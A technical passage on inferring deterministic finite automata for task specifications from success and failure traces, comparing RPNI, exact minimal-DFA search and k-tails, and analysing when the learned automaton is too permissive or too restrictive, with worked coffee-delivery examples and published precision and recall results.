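A clean violation is necessary for a constraint to survive, but it may not be enough. With *cdo* added to the other three failures, three states still suffice if *d* leads from *carrying* back to *start*, as if the agent had spilled the coffee. That automaton rejects *cdo* but accepts *cdco*, where the agent tramples a decoration, fetches another cup and delivers it. It penalises trampling less than the task intends because the milder penalty reuses an existing state.

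Forcing the right number of states isn't enough either. With the successes *co* and *coc*, the single failure *oc* rules out every two-state automaton. But one of the three-state automata that fit the data has the same arrows as the intended one and also accepts in *start*, so doing nothing or visiting the office without coffee counts as a success.

### Characteristic samples

A characteristic sample is a record that contains enough of the right traces to identify the task. The learner is guaranteed to return the intended automaton from this sample, and from any larger record that contains it and has correct labels.

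Which examples are enough depends on the learner. *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) shows how to construct a sufficient set of examples for RPNI, a learner that merges the states of a prefix tree in a fixed order. The construction is based on conditions by Oncina and García (1992). For the coffee task without decorations, it works as follows.

1. Take the shortest trace that leads to each state from which success is still possible. These are the empty trace, *c* and *co*.
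2. Extend each by one event, and keep every trace that can still lead to success. Together with the empty trace this gives seven traces: the empty trace, *c*, *o*, *cc*, *co*, *coc* and *coo*. Between them they use every arrow of the automaton.
3. Make sure that each of the seven is a recorded success or the beginning of one. The successes *co*, *cco*, *coc*, *coo* and *oco* are enough.
4. Whenever a trace from step 1 and a trace from step 2 lead to different states, record a success and a failure that separate them. The failures needed are the empty trace, *c*, *o*, *cc* and *oo*.

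The sample has ten traces, five of each kind. For a task with N states, the number of traces grows at most with the square of N, and none needs to be longer than 2N − 1 events.

RPNI builds a ten-state prefix tree from the five successes and then tries to merge each state with earlier ones, starting with the shortest traces. Merging *c* with the start would make the automaton accept *o*, a recorded failure, so RPNI rejects the merge. Merging *o* with the start causes no conflict, so early office visits now have no effect. The state for *cc* can't join the start, because the implied merges would make the start accepting, but it can join *c*. The state for *co* can't join the start or *c*, because either merge would make the automaton accept recorded failures. Finally, *coc* and *coo* join *co*, leaving three states with exactly the intended arrows.

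RPNI finds the smallest consistent DFA in polynomial time when the record is a characteristic sample. Parekh and Honavar explain that this is compatible with the problem's NP-hardness, which concerns arbitrary records. When the record is not a characteristic sample, RPNI's result is still often small in practice, according to *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016).

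An exact search for the smallest DFA also succeeds on these ten traces. The record separates the empty trace, *c* and *co* from one another, so the DFA needs at least three states. With three states, every arrow has only one possible target, because the record separates each of the seven traces from all but one state. So exactly one three-state DFA over the events *c* and *o* fits.

The two learners don't always need the same traces. If we remove *cc* and *oo* from the failures, RPNI makes the same merges and still returns the intended automaton. In the exact search, though, four automata now tie for the fewest states, with three each. One is the intended task. Of the others, one accepts any trace with an *o* after the first event, another accepts any trace with a *c* before the last event, and the third accepts any trace with at least two events. All three are permissive versions of the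 task, so a solver that picks arbitrarily among the four has a three-in-four chance of returning one of them.

When two automata tie for the fewest states, an exact search can return the wrong one. Radu illustrates learning from a very small sample with the language that contains only the trace *a*, treating missing arrows as rejections. He states that the success *a* and the failure of the empty trace are enough for both exact search and state merging. They are enough for merging, which starts from a tree with no arrow for a second *a*. But an automaton that loops on every *a* after the first also has two states and fits both examples, so an exact search could return that instead.

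The difference between the learners is larger when a task has outright prohibitions. Parekh and Honavar's construction leaves out the dead state, so for the task with decorations, the same ten traces are a characteristic sample for RPNI even though none of them contains a *d*. The prefix tree has no arrow for *d*, and merging never creates one. The learned automaton rejects any run that needs a missing arrow, so the prohibition on stepping on decorations survives without any recorded violations.

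An exact search over complete DFAs must put an arrow for *d* on every state, and the ten traces don't fix where any of these arrows lead. Each arrow can lead to any of the three states, so 27 three-state automata tie, and all of them accept some run with a decoration. The intended automaton has four states, so it isn't among them.

The remedy is to treat the dead state like any other when choosing traces. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) defines characteristic samples for complete DFAs this way, with a trace that reaches each state and continuations that distinguish each pair. For the decoration task, this adds 16 failures to the ten traces, to distinguish the dead state, and the target of every arrow into it, from the other three states. The failures include *d*, *cdo* and *cdco*, and the agent steps on a decoration in all 16. The intended automaton is then the only DFA with four or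 fewer states that fits all 26 traces.

### When the separating failures are missing

If a characteristic sample is incomplete, the result is no longer guaranteed to be correct, although it may still be, as it was for RPNI without *cc* and *oo*.

Removing a different pair of failures, *c* and *cc*, from the ten traces makes both learners return the wrong automaton. The record still has five successes, which use every arrow of the intended automaton, and three failures: the empty trace, *o* and *oo*. RPNI proceeds as before until it reaches the state for *co*. No remaining failure rules out merging that state with the state for *c*, so RPNI ends with a two-state automaton that accepts any trace with at least one *c*. An exact search returns the same automaton, since no other two-state DFA fits. The two removed failures are the only ones in the sample in which the agent got coffee and never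 delivered it.

How likely a record is to contain such runs depends on who or what produced it. Parekh and Honavar prove that RPNI probably finds the intended automaton if the examples come from a distribution that favours traces with a short description given the task. Such examples are more like those a helpful teacher would choose than those found in a log. They also cite experiments by Lang (1992), in which randomly drawn examples were enough to learn random DFAs approximately but not exactly.

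The proof relies on a calculation that applies to any source of independent runs. If a fraction p of runs break a particular constraint cleanly, the chance that n runs include no such violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a violation that occurs once in a thousand runs, the chance of seeing none is about 37% in a thousand runs and about 5% in three thousand. If the demonstrator always delivers the coffee, p is zero, so a longer record doesn't help.

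## Can the smallest automaton forbid too much instead?

Successes can be missing from a record too. If the agent never visits the coffee machine twice before a delivery, no recorded success contradicts an automaton that rejects *cco*, such as the one that requires an odd number of *c*s.

There is also a general reason to doubt that having few states makes an automaton accept too much. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of any complete DFA gives an automaton with the same number of states that accepts exactly the traces the original rejected. If the original was the smallest for its language, so is the new one, as Čevorová, Jirásková and colleagues (2014) note in *Operations on Automata with All States Final*.

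Now suppose we swap the labels in the record as well, so that successes become failures and vice versa. A DFA fits the original record exactly when its opposite fits the swapped one. The smallest automata for the two records are therefore the same machines with accepting and rejecting states swapped, and a permissive error on one record is a restrictive error on the other. If the fewest-states rule led to permissive errors on every record, it would also lead to restrictive errors on every record, so the number of states can't favour acceptance by itself.

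For example, complete DFAs with at most two states can recognise 26 languages, which form 13 pairs of complements. Any trace belongs to exactly one language in each pair, so 13 of the languages include it and 13 exclude it. The two one-state automata give one of these pairs, since one accepts every trace and the other rejects every trace.

The smallest automaton can forbid too much when the task is to obey an office's ban on coffee. A trace is acceptable unless the agent visits the office at some point after getting coffee, so the intended automaton is the one for the coffee task with its verdicts swapped. If the record has one success, the empty trace, and one failure, *co*, the smallest automata that fit have two states, and there are eight of them. None is a permissive version of the ban, and three are strictly more restrictive. One of these accepts only traces without an *o*, which keeps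 the agent out of the office even when it has no coffee. Another accepts only traces without a *c*, and the third accepts only the empty trace. The other five automata accept some traces that the ban forbids and reject some that it allows.

The symmetry is exact for complete DFAs but not for every kind of machine. A partial DFA may need a dead state before the swap, so its opposite can be one state larger. Čevorová and colleagues prove that this extra state is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, the language of at most n − 1 *a*s takes n states and its opposite takes n + 1. For a nondeterministic automaton with n states, the opposite can need 2ⁿ states. *A Factor-Two Lower Bound for Complementing Two-Way Deterministic Finite Automata* (2026) concerns deterministic automata that can move back and forth along a trace. Swapping the verdicts isn't enough for these automata either.

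### Counting the automata that tie

When several automata tie for the fewest states, we can count how many are too permissive and how many are too restrictive. For example, 54 three-state DFAs fit the record with the success *co* and the failures *c*, *o* and the empty trace. The breakdown below is a hand calculation, not a published result.

The three beginnings of *co* need separate states, which we can call *start*, *carrying* and *done* as before. Only *done* accepts. The record fixes two of the six arrows, since a *c* from *start* must lead to *carrying* and an *o* from *carrying* must lead to *done*. The other four have some freedom:

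- An *o* from *start* can loop or lead to *carrying*, but it can't lead to *done*, because *o* failed.
- A *c* from *carrying* can lead to any of the three states.
- A *c* from *done* can lead to any of the three states.
- An *o* from *done* can lead to any of the three states.

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 automata. They all have different languages, because in each of them the agent can reach all three states and no two states are equivalent.

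A restrictive version of the task must reject every trace that the task rejects, namely those in which no *o* comes after a *c*. The *o* from *start* must loop, or *oo* would succeed. The *c* from *carrying* can't lead to *done*, or *cc* would succeed. The two arrows out of *done* can lead anywhere, because the agent now reaches *done* only after a delivery. That leaves 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 automata. One is the intended automaton, so the other 17 are strictly more restrictive.

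A permissive version must accept every trace that contains a delivery, whatever comes next, so both arrows out of *done* must loop. The *c* from *carrying* can loop or lead to *done*, but it can't lead back to *start*, because the automaton would then reject *cco*. The *o* from *start* can have either of its two targets. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 automata, including the intended one. The other three are strictly more permissive, and they are the ones that tied with the intended automaton when the ten-trace sample lacked *cc* and *oo*. The remaining 33 of the 54 are incomparable with the task.

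On this record, most of the automata that err in only one direction are too restrictive. Five of the 15 traces of up to three events are deliveries. On average, the 54 automata wrongly reject 2.2 of these five and wrongly accept 1.7 of the other ten.

Adding labels changes the balance between restrictive and permissive errors. A recorded success removes restrictive errors by ruling out every automaton that rejects it, while a recorded failure removes permissive errors by ruling out every automaton that accepts it. The next table shows the effect of adding some of the ten traces that together identify the coffee task. In the last row, we swap the labels of the original record and compare the results with the coffee ban.

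| Record | Smallest automata | More permissive | More restrictive | Incomparable | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success *co*; failures *c*, *o* and the empty trace | 54 | 3 | 17 | 33 | 1 |
| The same, plus successes *cco*, *coc*, *coo* and *oco* | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same as the first row, plus failures *cc* and *oo* | 18 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee ban: successes *c*, *o* and the empty trace; failure *co* | 54 | 17 | 3 | 33 | 1 |

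Every wrong automaton that remains is too permissive if we add four more successes, but too restrictive if we add two more failures instead. All these automata have three states, so the difference comes entirely from the labels. As before, the result depends on which traces have labels, not on how many do.

### Fewer states can mean fewer traces

The inclusion theorem guarantees that an automaton accepts more traces than one with more states, but only if the smaller automaton is a merged version of the larger one.

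Suppose *a* stands for ringing a doorbell, and the only recorded success is *aaaa*. Its prefix tree has five states in a row. Merging alternate states gives a two-state automaton that accepts any even number of rings, (aa)\*. Merging the last three states instead gives a three-state automaton that accepts two or more rings, aaa\*. Up to length six, the two-state automaton accepts four traces, with zero, two, four and six rings, and the three-state automaton accepts five, with two to six rings. The gap widens as the length limit rises, because the smaller automaton accepts about half of all traces and the larger one accepts all but two.

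The fewest-states rule can also forbid too much. Suppose the intended task is to ring at least twice, and the record contains the success *aaaa* and the failure *a*. No one-state automaton fits this record, and the only two-state automaton that fits is (aa)\*, so the learner returns (aa)\*. This automaton wrongly rejects three and five rings. It also wrongly accepts zero rings, so it isn't a restrictive version of the task, but two of its three errors up to length six are restrictive.

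### Learners that start from a tree

Some learners start from a prefix tree of the recorded successes, which rejects every other trace. Each merge can add to the traces the learner accepts but never remove any. However, the learner may stop merging very early.

RPNI builds a tree from the successful traces, then merges states unless a merge would make the automaton accept a failure. If the record contains the success *co* and the failures *c*, *o* and the empty trace, the tree has three states. Merging the first two would make the automaton accept *o*, merging the last two would make it accept *c*, and merging the first with the last would make it accept the empty trace. RPNI therefore returns the tree unchanged, which accepts only *co*. No partial DFA with fewer states fits this record, so the most restrictive automaton that fits is also one of the smallest.

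Learners that also store failed runs in the tree aren't biased in this direction. The one in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) never merges an accepting state with a rejecting one. The version that Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe treats successes and failures the same way, since a merged state becomes accepting if either old state was accepting and rejecting if either was rejecting.

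With such a tree, merging can spread a failure to unseen traces. In the coffee ban, suppose the empty trace is a success and *co* is a failure. The tree has an accepting state, then a state without a verdict, then a rejecting state. If the learner merges the first two, the arrow on *c* becomes a loop and the arrow on *o* goes from the start to the rejecting state. The automaton then rejects *o* on its own, although the agent only failed when it took coffee to the office. The same merge in the coffee task made the automaton accept *o* on its own.

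In *DFAMiner*, Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) call a state without a verdict a don't-care state. They first build the smallest three-valued automaton that gives every recorded trace its label and every other trace no verdict. A logic solver then looks for the smallest ordinary DFA that agrees with all the labels. They mention that a 1995 paper by Alquézar and Sanfeliu called such three-valued automata "unbiased", and that its merging methods could produce automata that accept traces beyond the recorded successes and reject traces beyond the recorded failures.

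### Events that no trace contains

Once the states are fixed, the recorded traces may still not determine where some transitions lead. Bruynooghe, Blockeel and colleagues (2013), in *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language*, point out that the choice of target for such a transition affects which other traces the automaton accepts, but not which recorded ones.

When an arrow is missing, a learner can reject the run, stay in the same state, or let the solver choose a target. To compare these three conventions, suppose a learner has found the right three states for the coffee task from the ten traces that identify it. Then a new event *d* occurs that was in none of those traces. It might be harmless, like picking up the mail, or forbidden, like stepping on a decoration.

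| What the automaton does on *d* | If *d* is harmless | If *d* is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the run | Too restrictive | Correct |
| Stays in the same state | Correct | Too permissive |
| Moves to whichever state the solver chose | Of 27 automata, 1 correct, 5 too permissive, 5 too restrictive, 16 with both kinds of error | All 27 too permissive |

The 27 automata are the ones that tied earlier for the task with decorations. Order the states by progress, from *start* to *carrying* to *done*. If *d* is harmless, an automaton is too permissive when *d* sometimes moves the agent forward and never back, and too restrictive when *d* sometimes moves it back and never forward. There are five automata of each kind, so neither error is more likely if we choose among the 27 at random. But if *d* is forbidden, all 27 are too permissive, because the agent can still complete a delivery from any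 of the three states.

The solver's freedom here can depend on details of the encoding. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, require every event to have a target from every state, so the solver must pick a target even for events that never occurred in that state. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, include the same requirement because it speeds up the search, but describe it as redundant because it doesn't affect whether a DFA of a given size exists. The requirement still determines whether unseen events lead to a state or have no arrow.

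Letting missing arrows reject a trace shifts the balance towards restrictive errors. In the count of 54, this gives each of the four free arrows one more option, so the total rises to 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192. Of these, 95 are strictly more restrictive than the coffee task, and still only three are strictly more permissive. In some models, only a missing arrow can reject a trace. Čevorová and colleagues study automata in which every state accepts, which can represent systems such as production lines. These automata must be partial, because a complete one would accept every trace.

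The effect is larger if we count arrows instead of states. An automaton that accepts only *co* needs two arrows, while its opposite, which accepts everything else, needs eight. *Transition Complexity of Incomplete DFAs* (2010) finds that, in general, swapping a language for its opposite affects the number of arrows needed very differently from the number of states. For the record with *co* and the three failures, the partial DFA with the fewest arrows accepts only *co*, so a rule that minimised arrows would choose the most restrictive automaton that fits.

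*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. It also counts arrows, but leaves out loops, so only arrows that lead to a different state add appreciably to an automaton's size. A missing arrow means that the event changes nothing, as it does for Parac and colleagues.

Lauffer and colleagues use the same convention and give a formula for the size. With n states and k events, each arrow that isn't a loop adds ln k + 2 ln n, and other terms cover the states and events. By this formula, an automaton for the coffee task that ignores decorations has a size of about 16.2. One that forbids them has an extra state and three extra arrows, for a size of about 30.1. The method treats tasks as exponentially less likely the larger their automata are, so before the demonstrations are considered,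 the version that forbids decorations is about a million times less likely than the one that ignores them.

Loops are a good default when most unseen events are irrelevant. The Python library *dfa-identify* finds DFAs with the fewest states and has an option to choose the one with the most loops if several tie. On the record with 54 ties, this option picks the intended automaton, because only in that one do all four free arrows loop. But if the task also forbids decorations and no recorded run contains one, the option picks an automaton that ignores them.

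### Why permissive errors are still common

The symmetry shows that the fewest-states rule can err in either direction, but real records aren't symmetrical. Logs and demonstrations often contain many different successes and few failures, or many failures that all break the same constraint. The successes rule out restrictive automata, but the failures rule out few permissive ones. An agent that explores on its own is a partial exception, since most of its early runs may earn no reward.

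Even a record full of unsuccessful runs may contain few violations. Parac and colleagues separate goal traces from dead-end traces, in which the run ended without reaching the goal, and incomplete traces, in which the run hasn't ended. In the coffee task, *c* on its own could be the start of a successful run. But it is the only failure in the three-failure record that prevents the learner from merging *carrying* with *done*, and it does so only if the learner treats it as evidence that the task isn't done yet.

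Heule and Verwer found errors in both directions while working on the 2010 StaMinA competition. The organisers generated labelled traces from 100 random automata designed to resemble software, each with about 50 states and between 2 and 50 possible events. In such models, two states often have no outgoing events in common. Heule and Verwer explain that choosing the fewest states tends to merge these states anyway, because the merge contradicts no successful trace and the failed traces that would prevent it are rare. They say the result is "a very different (much larger) language".

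To avoid this, they changed how their program merges states. It favours merging states whose outgoing events overlap, and it rejects any merge that would give an established state an event that no success had used there. It also sends transitions that appear only in failures to a dead state. After this greedy stage, a solver searches for the smallest automaton that contains the result.

With these changes, the automata erred by rejecting too much instead. The program found about a hundred small automata for each problem and had them vote on every test trace. Accepting a trace when at least 10% of them accepted it solved more problems than requiring at least half, which had seemed the natural threshold. Heule and Verwer concluded that the automata "have a tendency to reject strings".

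They later compared thresholds on ten problems in which voting made a visible difference, using an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to good and bad traces. On one problem with two events, accuracy was 95% when half of the automata had to accept a trace and 89% when a tenth did. On one with 50 events, it was 94% with half, 97% with a tenth and 98% with one in a hundred. With many possible events, then, most of the automata were rejecting traces they should have accepted.

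Heule and Verwer leave the cause of this tendency to future work. Their restrictions on merging and their use of a dead state are plausible causes, since both make it harder for an unseen event to lead to success. If so, the results fit the symmetry argument, because the fewest-states rule made the automata too permissive when informative failures were scarce, and other parts of the program later made them too restrictive.

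Experiments by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that learning a prohibition can take many negative examples. In their grid, an agent must reach a recharging tile and avoid lava, and if it steps in water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The learning algorithm starts with two unlabelled demonstrations. It provisionally labels other runs as successes or failures, choosing labels that would make sense of the expert's behaviour, then searches for a small automaton that fits them. It learned that lava leads to a dead state, but the researchers say this took quite a number of negative examples because the search favours small automata.

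Lauffer and colleagues report that the learned automaton still had a permissive error, allowing the agent to visit two kinds of tile in an order that the task forbids. When they replaced it with several smaller automata that must all accept a run, the result matched the task exactly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch in their own result to the grid and the 15-step limit on planning, which made some different tasks look the same. They add that if a task forbids a kind of tile that doesn't appear in the grid, the learner can't discover the prohibition from demonstrations there.

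## How large is the error in measured experiments?

Most measurements of these errors come from software engineering, where researchers learn an automaton from a program's logs and use precision and recall to compare it with a correct model of the program. Permissive errors lower precision, and restrictive errors lower recall.

These logs normally contain no labelled failures, so the fewest-states rule would return the automaton that accepts everything. Researchers therefore use learners that stop merging earlier. The most common is k-tails, which Biermann and Feldman published in 1972. It builds the prefix tree and merges two states if their recorded continuations agree for the next k events. Merging often leaves a state with two arrows for the same event, and the automaton then accepts a trace if any of the trace's possible paths ends in an accepting state.

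In the coffee task, the successful run *occoco* uses every arrow of the intended automaton. The table compares the automata that k-tails and the fewest-states rule produce from this single run, counting errors on the 31 traces of up to four events. The counts were calculated by hand.

| Learner | States | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-tails, k = 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
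| k-tails, k = 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Fewest states | 1 | 31 | 15 | 0 |

With k = 1, the learner merges the empty trace, *occ* and *occoc*, because an *o* follows each of them. But *occoc* is one step from the end of the run, so the merge makes a single *o* from the start count as a success. With k = 2, the learner keeps *occoc* separate because the run ends after its *o*, and the error disappears. Neither version accepts *co*, since the recorded run starts with an *o* and no merge gives the start state an arrow on *c*.

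K-tails is a heuristic, so its results can't substitute for those of an exact search for the fewest states. On this evidence, the two err in opposite directions. But both methods merge states, and the k-tails experiments show how much damage a few bad merges can do in a realistic model.

### An upload that ends in a deletion

*Automatic Steering of Behavioral Model Inference* (Lo, Mariani and Pezzè, 2009) starts from two runs of a client for CVS, a system that keeps versions of files on a server. One run begins with an upload command and the other with a delete command. In both, the client then initialises its file-transfer library, connects and logs in. In the upload run, it next sets the file type, stores the file and appends to it. In the delete run, it changes directory, lists the file names and deletes a file. Both runs end with the client logging out and disconnecting.

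With k = 2, k-tails merges the state after the upload command with the state after the delete command, because in both cases the client next initialises the library and connects. The merged state doesn't record which command started the run, so the automaton accepts a run that begins with an upload and ends by deleting a file, which combines parts of the two recorded runs.

The runs first differ at the fourth event after the command, so k = 4 would prevent this merge. But the shared middle of two runs can be any length. Lo and colleagues say that people usually set k between two and four, and that a value like ten would stop nearly all merging unless the log were almost complete.

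### Precision from 0.17 to 1.00

Lo and colleagues measured the errors using existing models of the X11 windowing library, the CVS client and a set of business processes from IBM's WebSphere. They generated traces from each model until they had used every transition at least twice, ran k-tails on the traces, and compared the result with the original model. They did this 25 times per system with fresh traces. They also generated 100 random models at each of four sizes, and recorded 15 traces from the music player jlGUI.

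The table gives the average scores. The last two columns are for a version of k-tails with an added safeguard, which the next part explains.

| Correct model | Precision | Recall | Precision with safeguard | Recall with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X11 library | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| CVS client | 0.169 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| WebSphere processes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
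| Random, 20 states | 0.715 | 0.996 | 0.801 | 0.996 |
| Random, 30 states | 0.456 | 0.998 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Random, 40 states | 0.377 | 0.999 | 0.496 | 0.999 |
| Random, 50 states | 0.251 | 0.999 | 0.361 | 0.999 |
| jlGUI playlists | 0.579 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the CVS client, about five in six of the learned automaton's traces were wrong, while it rejected only 3% of the correct ones. Lo and colleagues attribute this to the protocol, in which many events at the start of a run determine what may happen at the end. On the WebSphere processes, the same learner made no permissive errors. They don't explain why, but presumably those processes have few stretches that look alike locally and differ later.

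On the random models, precision fell from 0.715 at 20 states to 0.251 at 50, even though the larger models had more data (about 15,600 events instead of 1,600). This is probably because a larger model has more pairs of states that match for a few events and then differ, and a long trace is more likely to pass through a bad merge.

Recall stayed near 1 throughout, but this is largely due to the design of the experiment. If the traces use every transition at least twice, they leave little correct behaviour for the learner to miss. In the jlGUI test, the researchers ran the player through four ways of adding songs, then wrote the correct model by hand to describe those same four ways, so a learner could hardly be too restrictive when compared with it.

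### Blocking merges that break a rule

The safeguard in the last two columns uses rules that a program finds in the traces before any merging starts. Each rule links two events in the form "whenever *a* happens, *b* happens later" or "whenever *a* happens, *b* has happened before". A rule qualifies if it holds every time *a* occurs and the number of occurrences of *a* is at least 20% of the number of traces. k-tails then runs as usual, but skips any merge that it detects would break a rule.

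In the CVS example, one rule requires a delete command before any file deletion. Merging the states that follow the upload and delete commands would create a path to a file deletion without a delete command, so the learner does not merge them. This raised precision on the CVS client from 0.169 to 1.000 with no loss of recall, and it added only 4% to 8% to the running time on all three real systems.

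The rules help much less on random models, where precision at 50 states rose only to 0.361. Events in a random model have no meaning, so few reliable rules link them. Even among the 53 models of that size where the safeguard blocked at least one merge, average precision rose from 0.197 to 0.404. The experiments also used a fast check that can miss violations, so some errors may have gone undetected.

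This safeguard has the opposite bias to the fewest-states rule, which drops constraints that no recorded run breaks. Mined rules treat a pattern that no recorded run breaks as a constraint, which is a good guess only if the pattern reflects how the program must work rather than a habit or a coincidence.

The two CVS runs alone yield 84 rules. The 20% threshold filters out nothing here, since an event that occurs in only one of the two traces passes it. The rules include that the client always lists file names before deleting a file, and that an append follows every upload. The protocol may require both, but a client that knows a file's name could presumably delete it without listing anything, and two runs are too few to determine what the protocol requires.

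The rules only block merges, so an accidental rule does harm only when it blocks a correct merge, which lowers recall. Recall hardly changed in Lo and colleagues' experiments, but their generated traces covered the models well and so contained fewer coincidences than an ordinary log would. Kang and Lo (2020), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, note that mined rules can include many false ones, so they generate new tests to look for violations of each rule. This works for software that researchers can run at will, but less well where a test could break something valuable.

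### Logs from ordinary use

The errors are quite different when the traces come from programs in normal use. In *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants*, Krka, Brun and Medvidovic recorded how eight applications, including a text editor, a mail client and a file-transfer program, called nine software libraries. They then compared the learned automata with hand-checked models of how each library may be used. K-tails had an average precision of 95% and an average recall of 34% with k = 1, and 98% and 33% with k = 2, so nearly all the error was restrictive.

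The k-tails model of a library for sending mail allowed only one message per connection. Its precision was 100% and its recall 20%. Krka and colleagues explain that k-tails turns accidental orderings of calls in the traces into requirements. In their sample traces for a stack (a data structure where programs add and remove items at the top), the program always checks whether the stack is empty before it looks at the top item, so the learned automaton requires this check even though the stack library doesn't.

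In *Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions*, Le, Le and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 Java classes, using traces from tests that the programs had passed. Plain k-tails averaged 92% precision and 17% recall with k = 1, and 94% precision and 14% recall with k = 2. One of the classes splits a text into pieces and returns them one at a time. With k = 2, k-tails learned a model of this class that rejected every run that repeated a call, so it couldn't handle a text with two pieces.

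The low recall probably arises because k-tails merges two states only if their recorded continuations match exactly. When a few programs with fixed calling patterns produce the whole log, states that ought to be merged often have different recorded continuations, so the learner keeps them separate. Unseen events don't explain the low recall, because Krka and colleagues removed from the correct models every call that never occurred in the logs, and Le and colleagues also removed the parts of the models that the logs never used.

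These restrictive errors therefore come from having too many states, and are weak evidence against the claim about the smallest automaton. For example, on one of Krka and colleagues' libraries, which writes HTML, k-tails had a recall of 26%. A method other than k-tails, based on conditions on the program's variables, produced a one-state automaton that allows every call, and it scored 100% on both measures. An exact search for the fewest states would have returned this same automaton, which was correct.

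One model can also have both kinds of error. In Krka and colleagues' test, k-tails with k = 1 had a precision of 64% and a recall of 30% for the stack. Raising k to 2 increased precision to 83% and left recall unchanged. In their example of a bad merge, the learner combines states from two runs, one with a stack of capacity zero and the other with a stack of capacity one, so the model allows a stack to lose its capacity halfway through a run.

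Le and colleagues' own tool, SpecForge, does better on recall. It runs seven existing learners, two of them versions of k-tails, on the same traces. It then checks which simple constraints on pairs of events each resulting automaton satisfies, such as "*a* never follows *b*" or "*b* always comes before *a*". SpecForge keeps the constraints that all seven automata satisfy and builds an automaton that accepts every trace obeying them. Its precision averaged 91% and its recall 55%, so it too was more often restrictive than permissive. However, its result depends on which constraints it keeps, since it neither merges states itself nor prefers automata with few states.

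Two of their variations bear on the earlier sections more directly:

- When SpecForge kept every constraint that *any* of the seven automata satisfied, recall fell from 55% to 10%. This is the cost of enforcing accidental regularities, and Le and colleagues name wrong constraints as the main cause of their low scores.
- When it left out constraints of the form "*b* always comes before *a*", precision fell from 91% to 15% and recall didn't change.

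"Coffee before the office" is a constraint of the second form. Losing such constraints was enough to make most of the accepted traces wrong, at least in these classes.

### How the sample changes the score

A learned automaton with a loop accepts infinitely many traces, so researchers estimate precision and recall from a finite sample. The choice of sample can affect these estimates as much as the choice of learner.

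The two-state automaton that accepts any trace with at least one *c* and ignores the office has a precision of 25% (1 in 4) over all traces of up to two events, 62% (16 in 26) up to four events, and 97% (1,981 in 2,036) up to ten. The automaton is the same each time. Its precision rises because most long traces happen to contain an *o* after a *c*, which satisfies the constraint that the automaton lacks. An automaton can therefore have 97% precision on long random traces even though it has dropped half the task.

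Published recall figures vary by similar amounts. Krka and colleagues and Le and colleagues both tested k-tails on a Java class that writes zip files, and recorded its use by the same program. With k = 1, Krka's group measured 37% recall and Le's group measured 0%. For a class that handles digital signatures, the figures were 61% and 8%. Krka's group sampled a thousand traces of limited length from each model. Le's group kept generating traces until every arrow had been used at least ten times or they had ten thousand traces. Le's group attributes the differences to this stricter sampling, though it had also corrected a few mistakes in the reference models.

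Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2020) discuss this difficulty of choosing a suitable finite part of an infinite set of traces in *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications*. They also want a measure to be monotone, so that adding wrong traces to a model always lowers its precision. To replace commonly used measures, which had failed this test, they propose measures based on the entropy of an automaton, which is also defined for infinite languages. None of the experiments above uses such a measure, so their averages are best read as showing the direction and rough size of the error.

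### Size against accuracy

*Size and Accuracy in Model Inference*, by Busany, Maoz and Yulazari, examines how the size of a k-tails model relates to its errors. Its small example uses a log of five file-transfer sessions. With k = 1, the model has 51 elements (21 states and 30 transitions) and accepts runs containing the event sequence *cd*, *lf*, *mkdr*, which occurs in no recorded session. With k = 2, the model no longer accepts this sequence, but it grows to 69 elements.

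Most of that growth was unnecessary. When they used k = 2 only around the event *lf* and k = 1 everywhere else, the model had 52 elements and still rejected the sequence. They then merged states reached by exactly the same beginnings, which doesn't change the language and left 46 elements. The final model is smaller than the first and more precise in this respect, although the first could perhaps be shrunk the same way. In their larger tests with k = 2, this merging reduced the typical model by 37%.

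Their precision figures need care because they treat a trace as correct only if it was recorded in the log. For each of 16 logs, they sampled runs containing a randomly chosen event from the k = 1 model, and fewer than 1% were correct. A perfect model with loops could score almost as badly, because it would also produce mostly unrecorded runs. The sequence in the small example may itself be harmless. If the labels mean changing directory, listing the files and making a new directory, it is an ordinary thing to do.

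Busany and colleagues make no claim about how well k-tails learns new behaviour, and they don't report recall, since a k-tails model always accepts its whole log. Their results show that smaller models tend to add more unrecorded traces, but not how many of those traces are mistakes. They also note that raising k doesn't always raise precision, even when measured against the log.

### The smallest automaton on agent logs

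None of these experiments runs an exact search for the fewest states on labelled successes and failures and then counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Such an experiment would be the closest match to learning a task automaton in reinforcement learning. The subjects also differ, because a library's rules of use are often about pairing, such as opening and closing a connection, while a reward usually depends on reaching a goal. The errors in reinforcement learning may therefore differ in size from those measured here.

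Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) include the smallest automaton, more or less by accident, in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They learned automata from the logs of language-model agents doing jobs such as fixing software, browsing the web and answering airline customers. They treated every recorded run as a positive example, including runs in which the agent failed its task, so the automata describe how the agents behave rather than what counts as success.

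One of the learners they compared was evidence-driven state merging. Without negative examples it merged everything and returned the one-state automaton on all ten datasets in their detailed comparison. This is a greedy method, but one state is the minimum, so an exact search would have given the same answer. The automaton could follow every step of every new run, and Cho and colleagues put its precision at zero. (They define precision as the share of invalid traces that an automaton rejects, which differs from the definition used so far, but an automaton that accepts everything rejects nothing.)

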